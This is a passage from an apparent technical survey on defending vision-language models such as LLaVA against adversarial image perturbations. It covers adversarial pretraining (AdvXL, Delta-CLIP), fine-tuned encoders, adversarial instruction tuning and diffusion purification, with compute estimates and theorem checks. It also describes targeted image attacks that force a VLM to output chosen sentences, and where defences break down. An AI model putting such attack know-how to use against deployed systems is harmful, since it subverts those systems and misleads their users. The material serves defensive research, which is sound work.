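| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 1.0 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 2.0 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 4.8 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 5.2 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
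| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 22.7 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, the larger network adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy while using more than three times the compute. With ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 13 million images, it adds 2.2 points. Even without longer training, the new images raise clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4. A shortage of varied images therefore limited the larger network's gains. The web-scale rows combine more data with longer training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

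Clean and robust accuracy mostly rise together in these results, whereas changing the weight in TRADES raises one and lowers the other. But the models were all tested on ImageNet after a final stage of training on it, so these figures do not measure zero-shot accuracy.

The billion-parameter model reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% under the same attack for the best earlier model. Larger scale also improved robustness to attacks not used in training. One of these limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, instead of the largest change to any pixel value. Accuracy under that attack was 70.4%, against 56.2% for the best earlier model trained with the usual limit on the largest change.

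### Delta-CLIP, a CLIP encoder trained on attacked images

AdvXL's headline models are ImageNet classifiers. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a similar recipe to produce a zero-shot model, Delta-CLIP (written ΔCLIP), which never has a final stage on ImageNet. It uses a ViT-H vision encoder and DataComp-1B, and training runs in three stages:

| Stage | Image size | Images processed | PGD steps | Budget |
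|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

The last stage uses the same image size as LLaVA-1.5. The text encoder first goes through ordinary training on the same schedule and then stays frozen.

Delta-CLIP's training has two other features, both unrelated to attacks. Half of the captions are synthetic descriptions written by a VLM, which are usually longer and more accurate than web captions. Training also includes a captioning loss, which trains the model to generate the caption word by word. Wang, Xie and colleagues found in early experiments that this loss helped both clean accuracy and robustness. Most ordinary models have neither feature, which matters when comparing them with Delta-CLIP.

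### The price of adversarial pretraining

As with fine-tuning, an attack with k steps multiplies training compute by about k + 1, because each step needs its own forward and backward pass. AdvXL lists relative compute of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for one, two and three steps, which matches the 2:3:4 ratio that k + 1 gives.

Image size matters as much as the attack. The encoder cuts each image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into one vector, or token. An image of 112 × 112 pixels gives 8 × 8 = 64 tokens, one of 224 × 224 gives 256, and one of 336 × 336 gives 576. Multiplying tokens by images and passes gives an estimate of the cost of each Delta-CLIP stage:

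| Stage | Tokens per image | Passes per image | Ordinary training, billion token passes | Adversarial training, billion token passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 3 | 328 | 983 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 | 131 | 524 |
| 3 | 576 | 5 | 74 | 369 |
| Total | | | about 530 | about 1,880 |

The attacks multiply the compute needed for this schedule by about 3.5. The last stage processes 2% of the images but uses a fifth of the total compute. The estimate ignores the text encoder, the captioning loss and the extra compute a transformer needs for long token sequences, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

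Wang, Xie and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute to CLIP training. By the k + 1 rule, a total of 5 to 10 times the ordinary compute corresponds to attacks of four to nine steps throughout training. Delta-CLIP needs less compute because it uses only two steps on most images. However, its frozen text encoder requires an ordinary training run, so a developer starting from scratch must do both runs, which together use about 4.5 times as much compute as the ordinary one.

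The schedule saves more compute than the attacks add. Running all 5.76 billion images with the third stage's settings would take nearly nine times as many token passes as the schedule does. For AdvXL, Wang, Li and colleagues estimate the equivalent saving to be about 20-fold.

The obvious comparison for these totals is CLIPA, a method for training ordinary CLIP models with less compute, which Li, Wang and Xie (2023) developed in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*. They found that large encoders lose little accuracy when most of their training uses small images and short captions, and both robust projects used this approach. The totals below leave out the extra computation for gradients, so they are useful only for comparison. The last two are estimates from token passes.

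| Model | Training | Main training stage | Compute, 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H | Ordinary | 32 billion images, 224 × 224 | 57 |
| CLIPA, ViT-H | Ordinary | 12.8 billion images, 84 × 84 | 4 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | Adversarial | 5.12 billion images, 84 × 84 | 4 |
| Delta-CLIP, ViT-H | Adversarial | 5.12 billion images, 112 × 112 | about 12 |
| FARE, ViT-L | Adversarial fine-tuning | 2.6 million images, 224 × 224 | about 0.02 |

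AdvXL took the same total compute as the ordinary CLIPA model, but used it to attack 5.12 billion images instead of processing 12.8 billion once each. Delta-CLIP needed about three times as much compute as CLIPA, but less than a quarter of what OpenCLIP's conventional training took. It trained for about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. An organisation that can train a CLIP model from scratch can therefore also train a robust one. Fine-tuning an existing encoder instead takes several hundred times less compute.

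### How much clean accuracy Delta-CLIP loses

Wang, Xie and colleagues say their models achieve robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance". Their results support this if the models are compared with OpenAI's CLIP. At an image size of 336 × 336, OpenAI's model reaches 76.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and Delta-CLIP reaches 74.8%. Under attack at 4/255, Delta-CLIP's accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for the best fine-tuned encoder in the same test, TeCoA trained at 4/255.

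OpenAI's encoder has about half as many parameters, though, and was trained on different images. The difference in size may matter especially here, because *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that adversarial training needs much larger networks than ordinary training. Comparing a large robust model with a small ordinary one can hide the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because a larger ordinary model would also have been more accurate. The results table contains no ordinary ViT-H model trained on DataComp-1B, but Li and colleagues had trained one, also with a final training stage at 336 × 336 pixels.

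| Test set | OpenAI CLIP, clean | CLIPA, clean | Delta-CLIP, clean | Clean loss against CLIPA | Delta-CLIP, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 7.0 | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 8.9 | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 3.1 | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% | 4.5 | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 77.4% | 63.3% | 14.1 | 42.9% |
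| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 82.7% | 46.1% | 36.6 | 21.6% |

Delta-CLIP has lower clean accuracy than this baseline on all six datasets. Its lack of OpenAI's private data, which seems to help on ImageNet-A, cannot explain its 46.1% there, because CLIPA trained on the same public collection and scores higher still.

Fine-tuned encoders may do so badly on ImageNet-A because they overfit to ImageNet or because the images are hard. Delta-CLIP had no adversarial training on ImageNet, yet it also loses little accuracy on drawings and renditions, more on ObjectNet and most on ImageNet-A. Overfitting to ImageNet can therefore explain only part of the fine-tuned encoders' losses. The rest probably comes from adversarial training itself, which seems to reduce accuracy most on images that are hard to classify.

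CLIPA also processed two and a half times as many images in its main stage, which favours CLIPA, while Delta-CLIP used about three times the compute. Delta-CLIP's last stage used a budget of 8/255, twice the test budget. A smaller training budget would probably have reduced clean accuracy less, as it did for FARE, but there is no such version to compare. The 7-point loss on ImageNet is therefore a reasonable estimate for this recipe, but not a precise measurement of how much training on attacks lowers clean accuracy.

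Caption retrieval looks like an exception. Delta-CLIP finds the right COCO caption for 68.4% of images, against 67.2% for CLIPA, and the right image for 49.2% of captions, the same as CLIPA. The synthetic captions may explain this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPS*, trained ordinary models on DataComp-1B with synthetic captions and a captioning loss, and their best model reached 76.4% and 57.2%, 8 points above Delta-CLIP on both measures. CLIPS uses the captions differently, so part of the gap may have other causes, but matching CLIPA does not show that adversarial training left Delta-CLIP's retrieval unharmed.

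### Robustness on specialised datasets

Web-scale training changes robust accuracy most on the fine-grained datasets, where fine-tuned encoders have very little of it. The ordinary model in this table is a CLIPA ViT-H trained on LAION-2B, another web collection, because Li and colleagues report results on these datasets only for that version. Its clean accuracy is therefore a less exact baseline than in the ImageNet comparison.

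| Dataset | CLIPA, clean | Delta-CLIP, clean | Delta-CLIP, robust at 4/255 | FARE, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | not reported | 91.7% | 88.0% | 12.7% |
| Aircraft models | not reported | 40.3% | 30.4% | 2.4% |
| Flower species | 79.6% | 77.0% | 66.8% | 12.2% |
| Pet breeds | 94.5% | 92.1% | 78.6% | 50.8% |
| Caltech-101 | 84.6% | 85.1% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2% | 95.1% | 68.0% | 27.2% |
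| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 78.1% | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| Textures | 71.4% | 60.0% | 45.4% | 17.3% |
| Satellite images | 64.0% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

Delta-CLIP keeps 96% of its accuracy in recognising car models under attack, while FARE keeps 20%. Similar prompts limit how far one class's score can exceed another's, but this result shows that a model can still be robust when its training data covers the subject. Photographs of cars with their model names are common on the web and rare in ImageNet. Flowers and aircraft show similar gains, probably for the same reason.

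On satellite images, however, Delta-CLIP's clean accuracy is 26 points below the ordinary model's, and its 5.0% accuracy under attack is worse than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. A billion web images evidently do not guarantee enough training on every type of image. This fits the theoretical result of Carmon and colleagues that extra examples help only if they are relevant to the task. A developer who needs robustness on an unusual image type would have to check how many such images the training collection contains, or add some.

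### Why staying close to CLIP limits robustness

A FARE encoder can replace the original in LLaVA without retraining because its output resembles the original's. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that the need for this resemblance also limits how robust the encoder can become. Their argument makes sense because a change of one brightness level is enough to move the original CLIP's embedding a long way, which means the embedding depends partly on faint detail. An encoder that matched the original on every possible image, including altered ones, would have the same weakness. FARE trains the encoder to match the original only on ordinary training images and to keep its output stable around them, but the encoder still has to approximate a function that changes sharply with tiny changes in the input.

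A VLM has to be trained to work with an encoder that is free of this constraint. Malik and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5's standard training with each of several encoders. This training fits a new connector, then adapts the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They also retrained FARE at 336 × 336 so that all the CLIP-type encoders used the same image size.

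The weaker of the two attacks runs 100 steps of Auto-PGD against a single correct caption or answer. The stronger one is the two-part attack that Schlarmann and colleagues used against several correct captions or answers. Each test used 500 images per dataset. In the table, "web" means adversarial pretraining on web-scale image-text pairs.

| Encoder and its adversarial training | COCO captions, clean | COCO, weaker attack at 8/255 | COCO, stronger attack at 8/255 | Text in pictures, clean | Text in pictures, stronger attack at 8/255 |
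|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP-L, none | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE, fine-tuned CLIP-L | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H, web then ImageNet | 106.3 | 70.9 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| CLIP-L, web only | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| CLIP-H, web only | 122.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

Under the stronger attack, the adversarially pretrained CLIP-L has three times the caption score of FARE's encoder, 53.1 against 17.9. Its clean score is also higher, 120.3 against 108.7. The two encoders have the same architecture, so model size cannot explain these differences. The weaker attack makes FARE look much more robust than it is, since the stronger one removes nearly two thirds of the score FARE keeps under the weaker attack.

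Removing the requirement to preserve CLIP's embeddings is not enough by itself, since LLaVA did worse with the ViT-B encoder, which also lacked that requirement, than with FARE. The pretrained encoders differ from FARE in both this requirement and the amount of training data, and no experiment in the study changes only one of them. The evidence shows that the two changes together work much better than fine-tuning on ImageNet while preserving CLIP's embeddings. AdPO, which trains an encoder on a VLM's preferred answers, improves on FARE but is similarly weak under the stronger attack, according to Malik and colleagues.

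AdvXL-H was pretrained on web-scale data and then adversarially trained on ImageNet, which again seems to have weakened the encoder. LLaVA scores 21.0% at reading text in images with AdvXL-H, against 42.3% with the CLIP-H encoder that skipped the ImageNet stage. Its robust scores are also lower with AdvXL-H. The final ImageNet stage gave AdvXL its record classification results, but it appears to do more harm than good when the encoder is used in a large VLM.

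Malik and colleagues conclude that training on image-text pairs matters more than scale. Their experiments do not quite establish this, because the encoder trained without text was also the smallest and learned from about a thousandth as many distinct images. A fair test would need an encoder adversarially trained on a billion images without captions.

They also propose a way to choose an encoder that needs little compute because it comes before training a whole VLM. They fit a single linear map from the encoder's output to CLIP's embeddings, then run zero-shot classification under a ten-step attack at 1/255. AdvXL's encoders stayed robust, while those trained only on ImageNet did much worse, the same order as in LLaVA.

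### How much the large VLM loses on clean images

The adversarially pretrained CLIP-L lowers LLaVA's average clean score from 100.3 to 96.1 on two captioning datasets and from 54.6% to 51.9% on four question-answering datasets. FARE lowers these averages to 87.6 and 48.5%. Pretraining therefore avoids most of the clean loss that fine-tuning causes inside a VLM. The remaining loss is smaller than Delta-CLIP's losses on hard zero-shot datasets would suggest. Captioning everyday scenes is easier than recognising the confusing photographs in ImageNet-A.

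Wang, Xie and colleagues got similar results with Delta-CLIP in LLaVA. When both encoders process images of 336 × 336 pixels, the original scores slightly higher than the robust one on reading text (46.1% against 45.1% on TextVQA) and on general questions (76.6% against 75.9%). In another comparison, Delta-CLIP appears to read text better, with 42.7% on TextVQA against 37.0%, but there it still uses the larger images while the original encoder works at 224 × 224.

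The earlier problem of models reporting absent objects mostly disappears. On POPE, LLaVA scores 85.9 with the original encoder, 84.8 with Delta-CLIP and 77.8 with FARE. Malik and colleagues found nearly the same pattern, with scores of 86.4, 83.4 and 77.1.

These comparisons still use OpenAI's encoder as the ordinary baseline. Liu and colleagues report that replacing it with a CLIPS encoder improves LLaVA on a range of benchmarks, so an ordinary encoder trained with newer data and methods would probably widen the gap.

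### Adversarial training of the whole model

LLaVA's language model can also go through adversarial training. Instruction tuning, the second stage of LLaVA's training, teaches the model to answer questions about images. The adversarial version changes each image to make the correct answer y less likely, then trains the model to give that answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(y_t\,\big|\,x+\delta,\;p,\;y_{<t}\big)$$

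Here p is the question, y_t is the next word or word fragment of the answer, y_{<t} is the part of the answer before it, and θ are the weights being trained. Every PGD step now needs a pass through the language model as well as the encoder.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this to a LLaVA with a Delta-CLIP encoder and named the result Delta-2-LLaVA (Δ²LLaVA). They trained one version with three attack steps at 4/255 and another with five steps at 8/255. The second took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs, far less compute than pretraining. The table gives caption scores on COCO and accuracy on general questions from VQAv2.

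| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| LLaVA with Delta-CLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Delta-2-LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Delta-2-LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

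The encoder provides most of the robustness. Training the whole model at 4/255 adds a few points under attack, but on clean images it lowers the caption score by 3.5 points and question-answering accuracy by 1.0 point. Training at 8/255 lowers the clean caption score much further, almost to FARE's level, and gives a worse caption score under the 4/255 attack than the model without the second defence. Its clear benefit is in question answering under the larger attack, where accuracy rises by 11.3 points.

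The version trained at 8/255 also did best against targeted attacks with a large budget of 16/255. The attacker ran 5,000 steps to force one of six sentences, on ten images per sentence. The attack succeeded in 3.3% of cases against this version, compared with 20.0% against the version trained at 4/255, 26.7% against TeCoA and 65.0% against FARE. Some of the images altered to control the robust Delta-2 models contained visible fragments of the target sentence, which makes the attack easier for a person to notice.

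### Why the encoder has to be robust first

Adversarial training of the whole model fails if it starts from an ordinary encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with the original CLIP, average scores on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 for captioning and from 54.5% to 36.5% for question answering. Both averages were still zero under the stronger attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that their attempt with an ordinary encoder produced a "completely crashed model".

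This is probably because an attacked embedding from ordinary CLIP contains little usable information about the image. Malik and colleagues froze the encoder in this experiment, so training could change only the connector and the language model, which cannot recover information the encoder has lost. The model can still lower its loss by relying less on the image and more on common answers, which would explain why it also became worse at describing ordinary images.

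The same training works with the adversarially pretrained CLIP-L. The table shows averages over the two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with the stronger attack at 8/255.

| LLaVA with adversarially pretrained CLIP-L | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLM training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

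For captioning, this is a poor trade for most users, because the clean score falls by 4.0 and the attacked score rises by only 1.9. If a fraction q of images came from such an attacker, the average score would improve only if 1.9q exceeded 4.0(1 − q), which requires more than two thirds of the images to be attacked. For question answering, the threshold is a little over one third. The loss could still be justified in a system where a single successful attack does serious harm, because the average score is then the wrong measure.

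More adversarial training did not help much. Extending it to LLaVA's first training stage, which fits the connector, changed the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 42.0 and question-answering accuracy from 30.2% to 30.7%. Five PGD steps gave slightly worse results than three.

Updating the vision encoder during adversarial instruction tuning lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, while slightly raising the clean score. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should freeze the encoder and train only the connector and language model. The encoder's robustness comes from training on billions of attacked web images, and further training on a much smaller set of instruction data seems to erode it. Delta-2-LLaVA gained robustness without freezing its encoder, but Wang, Xie and colleagues set the encoder's learning rate to a twentieth of the rate for the rest of the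 model. Small updates may therefore be safe, though no one has compared the two settings directly.

A robust encoder also gives little protection when it is paired with an ordinary one. Some VLMs combine several encoders to capture more detail. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with both the original CLIP and AdvXL-G, the billion-parameter AdvXL model. On clean COCO images, the pair scored 125.9 and AdvXL-G alone scored 110.4. Under the weaker attack, at 4/255, the pair's score fell to 18.1, while AdvXL-G alone kept 93.2. The attacker only has to corrupt the less robust encoder's output, and the language model does not learn to disregard it.

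## How diffusion purification works

DiffPure, the original purification method, adds a fixed amount of noise to every picture before a diffusion model removes it. DiffCAP chooses the amount separately for each picture. DiffPure-VLM also trains the VLM to tolerate what remains after purification. CLIPure corrects CLIP's embedding rather than the pixels.

### Adding noise and removing it

Developers train a diffusion model on pictures with varying amounts of noise, so that it learns to estimate the noise in each one. Adding the noise is the forward process. For a picture x whose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noised version at level t is

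$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=\exp\Big(-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds\Big)$$

Here ε is a random number, drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The first term fades the picture and the second adds the noise. The schedule β, which sets how quickly this happens, usually rises linearly from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1, so the integral is 0.1t + 9.95t².

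At t = 0.075, the integral is 0.0635 and α is 0.9385. The picture keeps 97% of its contrast (the square root of 0.9385), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.248. One unit on this scale is 127.5 brightness levels, so once the contrast is restored, the noise has a standard deviation of about 33 levels. An attack with a budget of 4/255 changes each pixel value by at most 4 levels.

The reverse process then goes back from t to 0 in small steps. Nie and colleagues used steps of Δ = 0.001, each of which computes

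$$x(t-\Delta)=x(t)+\tfrac12\beta(t)\Delta\,x(t)+\beta(t)\Delta\,s\big(x(t),t\big)+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$$

The second term on the right restores a little contrast. In the third term, s is the output of the diffusion network, which estimates the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable as a picture. The last term adds fresh noise z, about 5 levels in the first step from t = 0.075 and just over 1 level in the last, so purifying the same picture twice gives slightly different results. Purification is slow because starting from t = 0.075 takes 75 steps, each with a pass through a large network.

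Because neither process uses the classifier or any information about the attack, a ready-made diffusion model is enough. For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used a publicly available diffusion model for 256 × 256 pixel images. DiffCAP uses a pre-trained model from the same research.

### Why the attack fades before the picture does

A picture's content survives the noise because most objects cover many pixels. Averaging an evenly coloured patch of 20 × 20 pixels divides the noise by 20, from 33 levels to less than 2, so the diffusion model can recover the patch's colour accurately. Thin strokes and fine textures cover fewer pixels and are harder to recover.

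An attack also covers the whole picture, so averaging alone cannot explain why it disappears. At t = 0.075, an attack that shifts all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture by 4 levels is still 48 times as strong as the noise when both are measured along the attack's pattern. Anyone who knew the pattern could easily detect it. The diffusion model removes the attack because its pattern is unlike anything in the model's training pictures.

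A simple case shows how this selection works. To check their gradient calculations, Nie and colleagues worked out the reverse process exactly for data that follow a normal distribution. Suppose natural pictures vary along some pattern of pixel changes with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ after the contrast is restored. Their formula, combined with the forward step, implies that purification keeps this fraction of any change along the pattern:

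$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

The table applies the formula to three invented patterns, with s in brightness levels.

| Noise level t | Noise σ, in levels | Kept if s = 5 | Kept if s = 30 | Kept if s = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 20% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.075 | 33 | 2% | 46% | 99% |
| 0.15 | 66 | 0.6% | 17% | 95% |

At t = 0.075, purification almost erases a change along a pattern that hardly occurs in real pictures, and leaves broad shapes and colours nearly intact. It also removes a good deal of real detail that falls between these extremes. An attack made of patterns that vary in real pictures would survive much better.

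Real pictures do not follow a normal distribution, and one experiment shows the limits of the formula. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, computed attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. The attacks on ResNet-50, an older type of network, mostly changed fine patterns in the pictures, while those on the other two classifiers, both transformers, mostly changed medium and coarse patterns. Natural pictures vary more along coarse patterns, so the formula suggests that purification should help the transformers less, but it helped them more. The attacks may also have differed in strength, so this result does not refute the formula, but it shows that pattern size alone doesn't determine how much purification helps.

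Nie and colleagues also prove that as t rises, the distribution of noised attacked pictures moves steadily closer to that of noised clean pictures. The same is true of any two sets of pictures, such as dogs and cats. The theorem therefore shows that enough noise hides every difference, but not that the attack fades sooner than the content.

### Purified pictures are not restored originals

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that DiffPure moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from the originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them back towards the originals. The average distance from the original, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. The largest change to any single value rose from 8 brightness levels to about 81. A standard measure of visual similarity,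 which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

The distance also grew on ImageNet, with other attacks, and when the starting change was plain random noise. This makes sense because the purifier adds so much noise that many slightly different plausible pictures fit the noisy one, and the diffusion model produces one of them.

Liu and Wei then fixed the random numbers, so that every picture received the same noise. When they purified many slightly altered versions of one picture, the versions' average distance from their common centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. When they let the random numbers vary and started from a single clean picture, the results spread out to 3.28. With the random numbers fixed, purification therefore changes a picture somewhat but gives almost the same result whether or not an attacker has altered it.

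They call this effect compression and found that its strength predicts how much robustness remains when the random numbers are fixed. The rest of DiffPure's measured robustness comes from the randomness itself, which makes an effective attack harder to compute.

### Choosing the noise level

The right value of t depends on the images, the attack and the task. The table lists the values of t from Nie and colleagues' results. The last two columns are calculated from the noise schedule.

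| Pictures | Attack | t | Contrast kept | Noise, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Summed squared changes limited | 0.075 | 97% | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 95% | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Several types | 0.125 | 92% | 55 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.15 | 89% | 66 |
| Faces | 16/255 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 44% or 28% | 259 or 435 |

ImageNet images get more noise than CIFAR-10 images, despite the smaller attack budget, because they are much larger. Each object covers more pixels and stays recognisable under more noise. For face images, the noise exceeds the whole range from black to white. This works because the diffusion model was trained only on faces and the classifier has to recognise only one attribute. Raising t from 0.4 to 0.5 hardly changed clean accuracy at detecting eyeglasses (93.9% to 93.8%). Detecting a smile depends on finer detail, and clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.6% while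 robust accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.1%.

Nie and colleagues tried to capture the trade-off in a second theorem, which sets an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the original. The limit is the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t. At t = 0.075, one of these terms alone allows an average change of about 46 levels per value. Because the limit is smallest at t = 0, where there is no purification, the theorem describes the danger of too much noise but does not account for the benefit of adding some.

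Later papers sometimes report the wrong value of t for DiffPure, partly because the original paper is inconsistent. Its tables use t = 0.1 for the 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.075 for the attack that limits the sum of squared changes. The discussion of how t affects accuracy reverses the two values. According to the same passage, the second attack disturbs the picture least and needs the least noise, so the error is probably in the discussion.

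This matters for VLMs because Fu and colleagues set DiffPure to 0.075 when they compared it with DiffCAP on COCO. Nie and colleagues used twice that value, 0.15, for ImageNet, whose pictures resemble COCO's much more than CIFAR-10's tiny ones do. Amerehi and Healy kept 0.15 for ImageNet and also tried 0.1 and 0.125. "DiffPure" therefore means adding noise of 33 levels in Fu and colleagues' comparison, but 66 levels in Nie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

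### DiffCAP stops when the embedding settles

DiffCAP replaces the fixed t with a test on each picture. It relies on the fact that a successful attack is often fragile. A little noise can move an attacked picture's embedding a long way, whereas the embedding of an ordinary picture changes less. The procedure is:

1. Compute the picture's embedding with a small CLIP encoder.
2. Raise the noise level by 0.01 and compute the embedding again.
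3. If the cosine similarity between the last two embeddings is at least 0.96, stop. Otherwise repeat the second step.
4. Remove the noise with the diffusion model and pass the result to the VLM.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures. They added noise to all the pictures until the similarities between successive embeddings had the same distribution for clean and attacked pictures, then used the average similarity at that point as the threshold. Larger samples and other random draws gave nearly the same value, 0.958 ± 0.003.

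The type of picture made slightly more difference. Calibration gave a threshold of 0.95 for ImageNet photographs and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches. Under attack at 4/255, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 lowered zero-shot accuracy on the photographs from 69.2% to 66.7% and raised it on the sketches from 51.9% to 53.1%. The default of 0.96 is a reasonable compromise, at least for these two kinds of picture.

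DiffCAP needs about two thirds fewer noise steps than DiffPure at t = 0.075, which puts it near t = 0.025, or about 12 brightness levels of noise. Its stopping rule is not always enough, so Fu and colleagues imposed a minimum of t = 0.04 for attacks larger than 4/255. They knew the size of each attack, but the operator of a real system would have to guess it or apply the minimum to every picture.

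One experiment separates the benefit of stopping adaptively from the benefit of using less noise. With LLaVA on COCO, DiffPure at t = 0.075 scored 11.2 CIDEr points below DiffCAP under attack at 2/255 and 11.9 below at 4/255. With t fixed at 0.02, DiffPure trailed by only 5.2 and 5.9 points, so about half of DiffCAP's lead in the main comparison comes from DiffPure's high noise setting. Against a stronger attack at 8/255, however, DiffPure trailed by 18.2 points at the lower setting and 11.7 at the higher one. The adaptive rule has a clear advantage here because no single fixed level suited every attack.

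Two successive embeddings can also agree while both are wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that the attack is gone. Fu and colleagues support the rule with a theorem that puts an upper limit on the expected change in the embedding per step. This limit is proportional to β(t)√(α(t)/(1 − α(t))) and falls as t rises, but with their schedule it falls by only 7% between t = 0.01 and t = 0.075. It also falls in the same way for clean pictures, and the proof assumes noise levels above a very high minimum. The calibration on pairs of real pictures is better evidence for the rule.

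### The recovery theorem

That minimum comes from DiffCAP's main theorem, which states that after enough forward diffusion, a classifier gives an attacked picture its original label again. The proof uses randomised smoothing, a technique that runs a classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most frequent answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no attack δ can change this answer if

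$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

The left side is the length of the attack, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. On the right, σ is the level of noise added to each value, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent answer, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of any other. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.64 for 0.05.

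Forward diffusion fades a picture as well as adding noise. Fu and colleagues assume that fading does not affect the classifier's answer, so only the ratio of noise to picture matters:

$$\sigma(t)^2=\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}=e^{\,0.1t+9.95t^2}-1$$

Putting this into the smoothing condition and solving for t gives the noise level where the guarantee begins.

For example, an attack might change every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 4 levels. On the scale from −1 to 1, each change is 8/255, so the attack's length over the picture's 150,528 values is 8/255 × √150,528, or 12.2. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the bracket in the smoothing condition is 2.93, so σ must exceed 2 × 12.2 / 2.93 = 8.3. Then 0.1t + 9.95t² must exceed the logarithm of 1 + 8.3², which is 4.25, so t must be at least 0.65.

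At that level, the noise is more than 1,000 brightness levels per value, four times the range from black to white, and the picture has 12% of its original contrast. DiffPure uses t = 0.15 on ImageNet, and DiffCAP usually uses far less. By the same calculation, noise at t = 0.075 protects only against attacks with an L2 norm below 0.37. Such an attack could change a single value by up to 48 levels, or every value by about an eighth of a level.

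The theorem also assumes that the original label remains the most probable answer, with the same two probabilities, at every noise level up to t = 1. CLIP would therefore need to identify the object in 90% of noisy copies even when the noise is much stronger than the picture. With less demanding probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the guarantee starts at t = 0.87, where the noise is even stronger.

DiffCAP's schedule also fails another of the theorem's stated conditions, that the schedule's starting value be at least as large as the logarithm in the calculation. The starting value is 0.1 and the logarithm here is 4.25. Taken literally, the theorem would cover only attacks of about 0.16 levels per value, less than the smallest possible change to a stored pixel. The condition is stricter than is necessary for the proof, because the guarantee can begin before t = 1 as long as the average of the schedule's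 starting and final values is at least 4.25, and that average is 10.05. Using this weaker condition would repair the theorem but would not lower the starting point of 0.65.

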